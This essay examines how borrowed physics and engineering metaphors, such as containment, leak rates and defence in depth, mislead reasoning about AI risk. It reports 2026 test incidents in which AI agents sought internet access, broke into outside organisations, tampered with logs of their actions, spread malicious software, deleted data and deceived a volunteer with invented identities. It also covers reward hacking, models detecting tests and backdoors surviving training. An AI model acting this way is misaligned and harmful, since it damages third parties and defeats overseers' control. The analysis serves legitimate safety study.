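# When physical and engineering metaphors mislead reasoning about AI risk

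## How a borrowed concept supports a conclusion

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take much of their vocabulary from physics and engineering, including the containment of AI systems, the pressure that training puts on them, phase transitions in their abilities, feedback loops and takeoff. In its original field, each term has a fairly exact meaning, usually backed by an equation or a test procedure. An engineer who knows the pressure in a boiler can calculate the force on its walls. Someone who speaks of competitive pressure on an AI company may not be able to calculate anything, even though they use the same word.

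A physical metaphor misleads when a reader accepts a conclusion about AI because of a law that holds only in the field the metaphor came from. Physicists have carried concepts from one field to another for centuries, sometimes with great success, so borrowing is not in itself a mistake. To tell the good cases from the bad, we need an account of how a comparison between two fields can support a conclusion. Philosophers of science and psychologists have worked on this for decades, and one of their favourite examples, which compares electric current to water in pipes, is simple enough to check point by point.

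### The AI systems at issue

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as the next word. Each network has a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, a training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over an enormous body of examples. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour as rules, and researchers find it hard to work out the behaviour from the weights, which is probably one reason people use comparisons.

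Developers first train language models, the networks behind chatbots, to predict the next word, and then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. On a programming task, they want software that works, but they count the automated tests that pass. A model can get the same count by writing good code or by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers.

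An agent is a model that repeatedly picks an action, such as running a command or sending a message, and receives the result before picking the next. Scaling means building larger models and training them on more data with more computation. Average prediction error falls quite regularly as developers scale up, but success at any particular task is harder to forecast.

"AI risk" covers several kinds of harm. Criminals or governments may misuse a capable model, or a model may malfunction somewhere important. A model may also pursue goals its developers never intended, in ways they cannot correct. Much of the physical vocabulary appears in arguments about this loss of control, which rely more on comparison because direct experience is limited.

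### Source, target and mapping

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard terms. The source is the field that supplies a concept, and the target is the field that receives it. A mapping pairs items in the source with items in the target, one to one, though it may leave many items unpaired. In an analogical argument, the source and target are alike in certain known respects and the source has some further feature, so we conclude that the target plausibly has that feature or one like it, though never with certainty.

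*Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) describes an analogy in the narrow sense as an explicit and precise list of similarities, and a metaphor, such as "heat is a fluid", as an evocative comparison that leaves the list open. Someone who makes an analogical argument has committed to particular similarities, and a critic can show that one of them is false, but someone who only uses a metaphor has made no such commitment. They can therefore keep using the metaphor even after a critic shows that a particular similarity doesn't hold.

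The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, whose *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) shaped most later work on analogy, laid out analogical arguments in two columns, one for each field. Her simplest case, as Bartha retells it, compares the Earth with the moon to consider whether people live on the moon. Both bodies are spherical, so their shape is part of the positive analogy, the features that source and target share. The Earth has an atmosphere and the moon does not, so the atmosphere is part of the negative analogy, the features known to differ. The Earth has people, but the observer does not yet know whether the moon does. Features whose status is still unknown make up the neutral analogy, and every analogical argument is an attempt to show that one of them belongs in the positive analogy.

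Hesse called the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations, and the relations within one column, usually causal, vertical relations. The moon case shows why she needed both. It has one similarity and one difference, so counting them settles nothing. The argument fails because whether people can live on a planet depends heavily on its air and little on its shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a more extreme example from Peter Achinstein, in which two relations have exactly the same logical structure but the analogy between them supports no conclusion. The relations are "has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that congruent line segments do too.

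### Electric current as water in pipes

Teachers' most common comparison for explaining electricity is water flow. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) sets out the usual mapping. A pipe corresponds to a wire, a pump or reservoir to a battery, and a narrow stretch of pipe to a resistor. Water pressure corresponds to voltage and the rate of flow to current.

The mapping rests on two equations of the same form. Ohm's law gives the voltage difference along a wire as the current times a constant resistance, V = I × R. Poiseuille's law gives the pressure difference along a pipe as the volume of water flowing per second times a constant, p = Q × k. If two narrow pipes are joined end to end, the same flow Q passes through both, because water does not vanish or pile up. The pressure difference is Q × k₁ across the first pipe and Q × k₂ across the second. The total is Q ×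 (k₁ + k₂), so the pair behaves like a single pipe with resistance k₁ + k₂. The same reasoning applies to charge, so resistors of 2 and 3 ohms in a row act as one of 5 ohms, and a 10-volt battery drives 2 amperes through them.

When two identical resistors are connected side by side, each has the full voltage across it and passes the same current it would alone, so the total current doubles. The same holds for two identical pipes under the same pressure.

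These derivations use only the facts that the flow is proportional to the push and that nothing gets lost on the way. Both hold for slow water in pipes and for current in metal wires, so the comparison gives correct numbers for any such network, however complicated.

The analogy between electric current and water in a pipe gives wrong numbers for thickness. Doubling a pipe's radius at the same pressure makes a smooth flow 16 times as large, but doubling a wire's radius at the same voltage makes the current only 4 times as large. The difference comes from where the resistance arises. Water clings to the pipe wall and its layers drag on one another, so water in the middle of a wide pipe moves faster than water in the middle of a narrow one. Average speed and cross-section each grow with the square of the radius, so the flow grows with the fourth power. Electrons meet resistance throughout the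 metal, so their average speed does not depend on the wire's radius, and the current grows only in proportion to the cross-section.

The comparison between water in a pipe and current in a wire also fails when either is cut. Water pours out of a cut pipe, but cutting a wire stops the current everywhere in the circuit, because air blocks current at household voltages and doesn't block water.

| Water in a pipe | Current in a wire | Part of the analogy |
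|---|---|---|
| Smooth flow is proportional to pressure difference | Current is proportional to voltage difference | Positive |
| Water is conserved | Charge is conserved | Positive |
| Resistances in a row add | Resistances in a row add | Positive, and derivable from the two rows above |
| Doubling the radius multiplies flow by 16 | Doubling the radius multiplies current by 4 | Negative |
| A cut pipe leaks | A cut wire stops the current | Negative |

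Thickness belongs to the neutral analogy for a student who has learnt Ohm's law but never measured wires of different widths. The student could not tell from the words "flow" and "current" that inferences about resistors in a row are safe but inferences about thick wires are not.

### What licenses the step from source to target

Bartha's *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020) summarises two conditions for a good analogical argument. First, the person making the argument must state the prior association, which is the link within the source between the shared features and the feature they want to project onto the target. Second, there must be no compelling reason to think that this link could not extend to the target. To check this, one lists the critical factors, which are the features of the source that the link depends on, and looks for each in the target. At least one must be known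 to be present there, with none known to be absent.

Requiring a writer to state the link between the analogy and the conclusion works well for the pipes. The rule for adding resistances in series depends on proportionality and conservation, which both hold in wires. But the rule that halving a pipe's radius raises its resistance sixteenfold depends on water clinging to the wall. Electrons in an ordinary wire don't do anything similar, so a writer who had to state the link would see at once that this rule doesn't carry over.

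The test's weakness is that an argument passes more easily when we know less about its target. If nobody yet knew how electrons move, we would know of no critical factor that fails, and the sixteenfold rule would count as plausible. Bartha accepts this because by "plausible" he means only that a hypothesis is worth investigating. The behaviour of future AI systems is so poorly understood that a great many comparisons will pass, and we learn little from a pass about how probable the conclusion is.

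John Norton thinks the search for such conditions is misguided. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that only facts about the systems concerned can justify an inference. A scientist needs a "fact of analogy", a definite property or law that covers both source and target, and once she has it she no longer needs the resemblance. For example, she can derive the rule for resistors from Ohm's law and the conservation of charge without comparing circuits to pipes.

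Norton's failed analogies are instructive because they looked strong, each with a causal link in the source and a long list of similarities. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows, so eighteenth-century investigators concluded that heat was a substance that nothing could create or destroy. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work convert into one another. Light behaves as a wave, and sound and water waves need a medium, so physicists posited an ether to carry light. The ether lost support after Einstein introduced relativity.

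The analogies that Norton counts as successful have been tested by measurement. The Reynolds analogy, for example, compares how a fluid moving through a tube loses momentum to the wall by friction with how it loses heat to the wall. If the same mechanism carries both, then a number for friction, f, and a number for heat transfer, the Stanton number St, should satisfy f/8 = St. This would be useful because friction is easy to measure from the drop in pressure and heat transfer is not. In Norton's account, engineers tested the equation rather than weighing similarities against differences. They found that it fails when the fluid flows in smooth layers and for liquids even in turbulent flow, and that it is a rather poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow.

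The liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus also had mixed results, and only experiments showed which of its predictions were right. Physicists in the 1930s treated the nucleus as a drop held together by something like surface tension, with an energy proportional to its surface area. The model predicted wider gaps between the energy levels of excited nuclei than experiments found, but it reproduced the limit beyond which a nucleus splits. By that calculation, the square of the number of protons divided by the total number of protons and neutrons must stay below about 42. The value for uranium-238, which is prone to fission, is about 35.5.

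Bartha replies that Norton's standard comes too late to help at the start of an inquiry. Some nineteenth-century physicists guessed that atoms emit light as a tuning fork emits sound, and looked for whole-number ratios among the frequencies of hydrogen's spectral lines. They hoped to find a law common to both, but had no independent evidence for one. The idea failed. Bartha holds that it was still reasonable to try, but on Norton's account nothing would have justified trying it.

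Bartha and Norton partly agree, since Bartha grants that nearly every analogy that turns out to be true ends in a fact that unifies the two fields. They disagree about what an analogy is worth before that fact is known, and the answer seems to depend on how the analogy will be used. A researcher choosing an experiment can work to Bartha's standard, because a wrong guess only wastes an experiment. A government that sets a legal threshold because AI "is like" some physical process needs to meet Norton's standard, or else should admit that it is acting on a possibility of unknown probability, though doing so is sometimes right.

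### How people draw the inference anyway

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes how people reason by analogy, rather than how they ought to. As *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) summarises the theory, a person matches relations in a source field to relations in a target field and largely ignores what the objects are like, so comparing electricity to water does not imply that electricity is wet. If the source contains another relation that connects to the matched ones but has no counterpart yet in the target, the person projects it onto the target. Gentner calls the result a candidate inference. People can do this without being told to compare the two fields, and without noticing.

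People prefer analogies that map whole systems of connected relations over those that map isolated ones. This may be part of the appeal of physics as a source. Mathematical laws are about as tightly connected as knowledge gets, as Gentner and Gentner point out, and a reader who accepts one piece can easily draw a long chain of further inferences. But tight connection is not evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample, which argues that because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, perhaps life exists on Mars. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, because both are freezing. But cold makes life less likely, so the case for life is stronger for early Mars, even though it matches Antarctica less completely.

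Gentner and Gentner tested whether talk of flowing electricity is only a manner of speaking. They asked 36 students with little physics to compare the current in various circuits, and then asked how they had pictured electricity. Seven had consistently pictured a flowing fluid and also understood how water behaves. Eight had consistently pictured moving objects, such as a crowd. The fluid group did better on combinations of batteries, and the crowd group did better on combinations of resistors. The resistor result is apparently because two gates side by side obviously let more people through, while two narrow pipes suggest two obstacles. The samples are tiny, but the experimenters had predicted this pattern. In an interview, one student got parallel resistors wrong when picturing pipes, then got them right after switching to a crowd at the experimenter's suggestion.

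In a second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught each of 18 students one of three pictures. The students who learnt the crowd picture again did better on parallel resistors. Contrary to a second prediction, students who learnt to think of a battery as a raised reservoir did no better than the others on parallel batteries. These students turned out not to understand reservoirs either, and answered only 35 per cent of the questions about water flow correctly. The same problem arises when a writer borrows a technical term, because a reader who has only a vague idea of a phase transition or a chain reaction will apply that vague idea to the new subject.

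A writer who uses a borrowed term such as "chain reaction" supplies a distant analogy that readers would seldom think of by themselves. In a study that Gentner reports, participants had to use an analogy to persuade someone, in scenarios that the experimenters had built to parallel films the participants had seen. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when the two shared only the underlying structure. A borrowed term removes this difficulty, which might otherwise limit the danger of a misleading analogy. The reader still has to complete the last stage in Gentner's account, which is to check the candidate inferences against what is known of the target. Experiments on metaphor can test whether readers of texts about AI are swayed before they make that check.

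### Four questions for a borrowed word

The water example shows what such a check has to cover. The rule for resistors can be trusted because "flow" stands for something measurable on both sides, litres per second in a pipe and amperes in a wire, and because the same law relates it to the push. The law has limits on both sides. Fast water turns turbulent, and the pressure it needs then rises nearly with the square of the flow. A lamp filament heats up as it glows, and its resistance climbs to roughly ten times the cold value. And anyone with a battery, a meter and two resistors could have found the rule false. Hence four questions to put to any borrowed concept:

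1. What quantity does the word name in the target?
2. Which law does the speaker claim for that quantity?
3. Over what range does the law hold?
4. What observation would refute the claim?

If an inference has good answers to all four questions, and the observation named in the last answer has been made and did not contradict it, the inference rests on a law shared by the source and the target. The reader may then use the source's equations in the target, within the stated range, and the inference would meet Norton's standard.

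Other comparisons leave some of the questions unanswered but suggest how to answer them, which makes them useful prompts. Benjamin Franklin, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He observed that points attract the fluid, admitted that he did not know whether they attract lightning, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." A prompt is useful because of the test it leads to, and it can be useful even when the answer is no, as with the tuning forks.

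If a speaker cannot name a quantity, or cannot name an observation that would count against the claim, but draws the conclusion anyway, the conclusion is an assumption that the metaphor does not support, though it may still be true.

These verdicts apply to single inferences, so the same borrowed concept can receive all three. The picture of electricity as water in pipes is an example. An electrician who adds resistances relies on a law that holds for both electricity and water. A student who wonders whether a wire twice as thick carries sixteen times the current, and then measures it, uses the picture as a prompt. A householder who keeps a bulb in every socket to stop electricity from dripping onto the carpet makes an assumption.

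## Containment

In nuclear engineering, a "containment" is the heavy shell around a power reactor and its cooling pipes. If a pipe breaks, the shell has to hold the steam and any radioactive material that escapes with it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and requires their operators to test these shells for leaks. The NRC's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011), which sets out the tests, defines the containment as an "essentially leak-tight barrier". The word "essentially" matters because every containment leaks a little, and the rules concern how much.

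Designers of a reactor containment building know the hazard in advance. They work from a design-basis accident, which the NRC's *Design-basis accident* entry defines as one that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. They use it to calculate the highest pressure the building would have to hold. The NRC's licence terms for one plant, H. B. Robinson Unit 2, give the peak pressure as 40.5 pounds per square inch above the outside air and allow the building to leak 0.1 per cent of its air, by weight, every 24 hours. At that rate, the building would lose only about 3 per cent of its air in a month, even if the pressure stayed at its peak.

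To measure overall leakage, operators pressurise the whole building. They also test the places where something passes through the wall, such as airlock doors, electrical cables and valves. Several rules keep the tests from understating leakage. Operators may not repair anything between the start of the inspection and the overall test, and they must close each valve in the normal way, without tightening it afterwards. They also drain and vent pipes so that the valves are exposed to the same air pressure as they would be after an accident.

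Operators may run the overall leakage test at half the peak pressure if they have first measured the building's leakage at both pressures. The milder test can replace the more severe one because those measurements show how leakage changes with pressure. For example, if a new building leaks 0.03 per cent a day at half pressure and 0.06 per cent at full pressure, the limit of 0.1 per cent a day at full pressure becomes 0.05 per cent at half pressure.

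For a reactor, all four questions have answers. The quantity is a leakage rate, a measured relation links it to pressure, the claim holds up to the peak pressure of the design-basis accident, and a bad test result refutes it. Containment buildings still fail their tests fairly often. *Reliability analysis of containment isolation systems* used plants' incident reports and leak tests to estimate roughly that small leaks above the permitted level make a containment unavailable about 30 per cent of the time, and large leaks between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

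### Three uses of the word in AI

Writers on AI most often use "containment" to mean limiting what a running system can do. Developers put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which a program can reach only certain files, machines and networks. Making Science Public's blog post on AI metaphors, *Sandboxes and moats* (2026), counts "sandbox" among the borrowed software terms that are essentially neutral because, once explained, they simply describe how things work.

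The word "sandbox" seems right for an engineer, who can print out the list of permissions, but it also suggests a place where actions have no consequences. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published an example from training in which a model noticed that paying with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox anyway. The model was in fact in a sandbox, but Anthropic worries that models may not reliably recognize when they are in one.

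"Containment" can also mean keeping a model's weights from being stolen or copied. The weights are a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. There is a physical limit on how fast the file can leave. If a developer lets only 10 megabits a second out of the data centre, copying out a one-terabyte file takes more than nine days. But the harm does not grow in proportion to the amount leaked, as it roughly does with radioactive gas. Half of a weights file may be of little use, while a complete one lets the thief run the model and make as many copies as they like.

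Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft's AI division, uses "containment" more broadly in *The Coming Wave* (2023) to mean the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use. He argues that history gives little reason to expect containment to succeed, but that societies must find a way to achieve it anyway. Containment in this sense is closer to diplomacy than to engineering, and its nearest precedents are arms-control treaties. When the American diplomat George Kennan recommended the containment of the Soviet Union in 1947, he was writing about an adversary that he expected to probe for weak points.

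| | Reactor building | Running AI system | Model weights | A whole technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of the air lost per day | Share of runs with an action outside the permitted limits | Complete copies outside the developer's control | Organisations able to build or use it |
| Law | Leakage depends on pressure in a measured way | None for the boundary itself; ordinary probability if the runs are alike | None for theft; the speed of the connection sets a minimum copying time | A historical tendency for useful technologies to spread |
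| Range | Up to the peak pressure of the design-basis accident | Models and tasks like those in the test | Copying over connections that the developer controls | Not stated |
| What would refute a claim of containment | A leakage rate above the limit | One unpermitted action | One copy found elsewhere | Spread beyond a limit that someone has named in advance |

The answers get weaker from left to right. For a running system, a tester can count violations. For weights, a developer who finds no stolen copy has learnt little, since a careful thief would keep it hidden. A technology may have no boundary at all, because a second laboratory can invent it independently and so spread it without any leak. Neither a reactor's thick walls nor one leaky sandbox shows whether governments can contain AI in Suleyman's sense.

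### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, an agent has to break into a computer that the testers set up for the purpose. Testers usually switch off the public product's safeguards to find out the most the model can do.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered part of its systems and that the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing them in an environment closed to the internet except for one internal service for installing software. The agents used substantial computation to look for internet access, found a way, and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. According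 to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated with one another and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

In response to the news, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In a September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first review had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, a model published malicious software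 on a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, a model attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.

One testing partner, Irregular, had built all four of Anthropic's test environments. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

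The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in late July. AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 10 runs out of 122 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the programmer refused.

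### Whether the models escaped

Something escapes when it gets past a barrier, as OpenAI's models did. According to Anthropic's July account, its own models did not escape, since they reached the internet by an open path and made no deliberate attempt to leave the test environment. In SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck likewise distinguishes getting out of a sealed environment from walking through a door that someone left open. Irregular also denied that there had been a "sandbox escape". The trade press was less careful. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* puts "escape" in quotation marks for Anthropic's case, but its headline calls both companies' incidents "containment breaches".

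The fourth incident resembles a breakout least of all. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its intended target unreachable, so the task was impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other ways to finish and broke into a machine belonging to an outside party. The model's behaviour was harmful, but comparing it to a prisoner's escape is not very accurate, because the model repeatedly tried to end the exercise.

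As AISI states, its agents did not escape in any sense. The sandbox separated them from the institute's internal systems, and none of them tried to break into those. Anyone who measured the test's safety by counting escapes would have recorded zero, even though an agent was deceiving strangers over the internet.

One can reply that this is pedantry and that the vocabulary of containment still helps people identify the right failure. The experts interviewed in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed weak test environments. One of them, Aviv Nahum of Above Security, called the incidents "preventable security mistakes". Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

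Reactor engineers also have a precedent for containment failing without anyone breaking it. According to the NRC, the Palisades reactor in Michigan ran for about a year and a half with valves in its containment locked open, and nobody knew. The NRC's *IE Information Notice No. 79-26* (1979) traces the event mainly to poor procedures. The valves were missing from the checklist that operators worked through before each start-up from cold. Nothing escaped because no accident happened in that time, but the containment had still failed. This is quite close to what happened at Irregular, where nobody had verified that the connection was closed.

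The reply therefore works for "containment failure", which describes the state of the boundary, but not for "escape", which describes something the contents did. Even "containment failure" leaves out part of the cause. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had changed its mind, and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet.

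Anthropic restarted the recorded runs at key moments with the text slightly changed. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that this was allowed. Restarted with no change, it acted against the company's system in about 69 per cent of cases. Adding proof that the company was real hardly changed that rate. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23 per cent, and most of those cases were harmless reading of pages. An explicit instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. The internet connection was equally open each time, so someone who thinks only about the boundary would miss the remedy of telling the model what it may not do.

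Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most worrying model, responded less well to clearer signs that the environment was real. They made it more willing to admit that it might cause harm but didn't change its behavior much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The closed connection matters more for a model like that.

### What carries over from the reactor

The comparison between a reactor building and a sandbox is a good prompt for engineers. In Hesse's terms, the positive analogy has at least three items: both have a boundary that can be defined before operation, both have a finite list of known places where something might get out, and both can be tested for leaks. Appendix J requires operators to total the leakage through welds, valves, fittings and everything else that penetrates the wall. Anthropic concluded in July that carefully checking every route to the internet before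 the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A tester who had adopted the habit of the valve checklist and learned the lesson of Palisades would have made those checks. After Palisades, the NRC considered periodic or continuous tests to detect unknown openings, and AISI is now building monitoring for use while a test runs.

Writers who compare AI containment to a reactor building seldom mention some of the differences. Air leaks through each hole in the building at a rate that depends on the pressure and the size of the hole, so a small hole remains a small problem. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, searched for a way out, and an agent that searches needs only one. If it can find the smallest hole and send everything through it, measuring the total area of the holes is of little use.

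Radioactive gas also cannot copy itself. Another NRC study found that the allowed leakage rate could rise ten to a hundred times without significantly changing the estimated radiation dose to the public, because small leaks contribute so little to it. Model weights have no comparable tolerance, since a single complete leak may be as bad as a hundred. None of Anthropic's incidents involved such a leak, and the company reports that no model copied itself out. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might continue to operate outside their developers' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. At that stage, "contain" would mean something closer to what health authorities do in an epidemic than to keeping something behind a wall.

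Pipes, cables and staff pass through the wall of a reactor containment building, and in some designs so does the steam that drives the turbine, although people also tend to picture containment as a sealed box that nothing needs to enter or leave. Engineers can tell the useful traffic from the dangerous traffic, and valves shut automatically when an accident begins. An AI agent's useful and harmful actions, however, both consist of text and commands, often sent over the same connection. OpenAI's agents needed to install software, and AISI's needed to download tools. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut its tests off from the internet entirely until it has a new process for containing models. This is safer, but an agent in a fully sealed environment may show less of what it could do outside.

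The "escape" metaphor also leads people to treat a release as a single event, after which everything is lost. The reactor metaphor does not have this problem, because leakage from a reactor is a rate. The Decoder reports that, by Hugging Face's analysis, the agents carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. At least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising that its models were responsible. So there was a long period in which someone could have intervened. AISI terminated its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier.

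### How much a clean test proves

Leak testing can be applied to AI to calculate an upper limit on the rate of releases. Suppose a team runs an agent 3,000 times in a sandbox and records no release. If the chance of a release on each run is p, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. At any higher rate, the team would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one release. The upper limit on the rate is therefore about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

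That assurance is weaker than it may sound. If the release rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, the next 3,000 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including a release, and a company that made a million runs should expect about a thousand releases.

The figure agrees with the H. B. Robinson limit only by coincidence. It comes from a law of probability and would hold just as well for 3,000 light bulbs. As Norton would expect, we no longer need the resemblance to a reactor once we know the law. But the law applies only if every run has the same chance of a release, no run affects another, and the later runs resemble the ones in the test.

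None of these conditions held in the 2026 incidents. In Anthropic's July review, 6 runs out of 141,006 ended in unauthorised access, or about 0.004 per cent. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had about an 88 per cent chance of including none of the six. But the six were clustered in one partner's environments, and four were repetitions of the same exercise. In AISI's test, 8 per cent of runs included unsanctioned actions, a rate almost two thousand times as high. The two organisations counted somewhat different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a bound from one set of tests would have been useless for the other.

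The runs at AISI were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A first release made the next one easier, which the formula does not account for.

Developers also replace their models every few months, and the failure rate can change a great deal when they do. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. In a separate set of tasks that agents could finish only by probing or breaking a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in 59 per cent of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. The results are encouraging for Mythos 5.1, but nobody has a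 formula for predicting its successor's failure rate from them, as reactor operators have for converting a result at half pressure into a limit at full pressure.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test resemble real use. In every harmful run of Anthropic's simulated exercise, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside the simulation. A low rate of harmful runs might mean the model is careful, and a high rate might mean only that it detected the test. Reactor operators don't have this problem, because air leaks through a faulty valve at the same rate during an inspection as at any other time.

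## Safety layers, margins and levels

The fuel in a nuclear reactor sits in sealed metal tubes inside a steel vessel, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Radioactive material has to get through all three to reach the public. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protections against the same hazard, each meant to work if the others fail. AI developers have borrowed the term, along with the safety factor, the graded safety level, the guardrail and the safety case. Each of these works in engineering only under certain conditions, which AI systems may not meet.

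### Defence in depth

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of defence in depth. Each protection is a slice of cheese, its holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show why the idea appeals to people working on AI. Ten poor safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as with one safeguard.

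Most real safeguards fall between these extremes. Suppose a developer puts three safeguards between a user and a dangerous answer, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1 per cent. If instead half of each safeguard's failures come from one fault shared by all three, they fail together at least 5 per cent of the time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima caused one when it left several reactors without backup power at once.

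| | Independent failures | One shared fault, 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard fails | 10% | 10% |
| All three fail together | 0.1% | About 5% |
| All four fail together, after adding another of the same kind | 0.01% | About 5% |
| Attacks expected to beat all three, out of 100 | 0.1 | 5 |

With the shared fault, the risk is about fifty times what multiplying the three failure rates gives, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness hardly changes it. A developer who tests each safeguard separately will not notice the fault, because each one fails 10 per cent of the time in both columns. Running the same 100 attacks against all three together would probably show whether the failures are independent. If they were, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that no attack got through all three.

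Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities also gives only the risk of a single attempt. Attackers can try again, and as with repeated sandbox runs, even a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt soon becomes a substantial overall risk.

The rates can be multiplied only if the safeguards protect against the same event. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth across the model lifecycle", with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. A research sandbox does not stop a customer from misusing the released product, so some of these measures cover different hazards and do not back each other up.

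### Evidence of shared faults

In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for four layers of protection against misuse, particularly for help with weapons. Access controls would fit the safeguards to the users. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful text, would screen questions and answers in real time. Slower classifiers would then examine the answers more closely, and a response team would deal with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards. Customer vetting, which is part of access control, probably fails for different reasons than the classifiers do. But both sets of classifiers process much of the same text, so disguised text that gets past one may get past the other. The response team would learn of new jailbreaks partly from the slower classifiers, so it could miss what they missed unless an outside tester reported it.

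Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making models safer to see which of them might fail under the same conditions. They judged that three inexpensive methods shared five of the seven conditions they considered. In the first method, people rate a model's answers; in the second, another AI rates them; and in the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. All three could fail if, for example, a model pretends to share its developers' goals, or if answers are as hard to judge as to produce. Combining them would therefore add much less protection than combining three methods that fail under different conditions.

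A more promising pair is debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter patterns inside the network linked to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only weakness these two clearly share is that a model may apply what it learnt in safety training to new situations in dangerous ways. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when all the other methods do.

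These are judgements, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. In their table, they mark one method, iterated amplification, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The researchers had planted the backdoor, so the experiment shows that safeguards can fail together but not how often they do.

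Safety layers may also share a fault in the tests used to check them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. Developers rely on tests to check training methods, filters and monitors, so a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could make several weak layers look strong.

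The incidents of 2026 are a clearer example. Although Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are competitors, models from all three reached outside organisations during tests with the same contractor, Irregular. It would therefore have been wrong to count the companies' precautions as independent.

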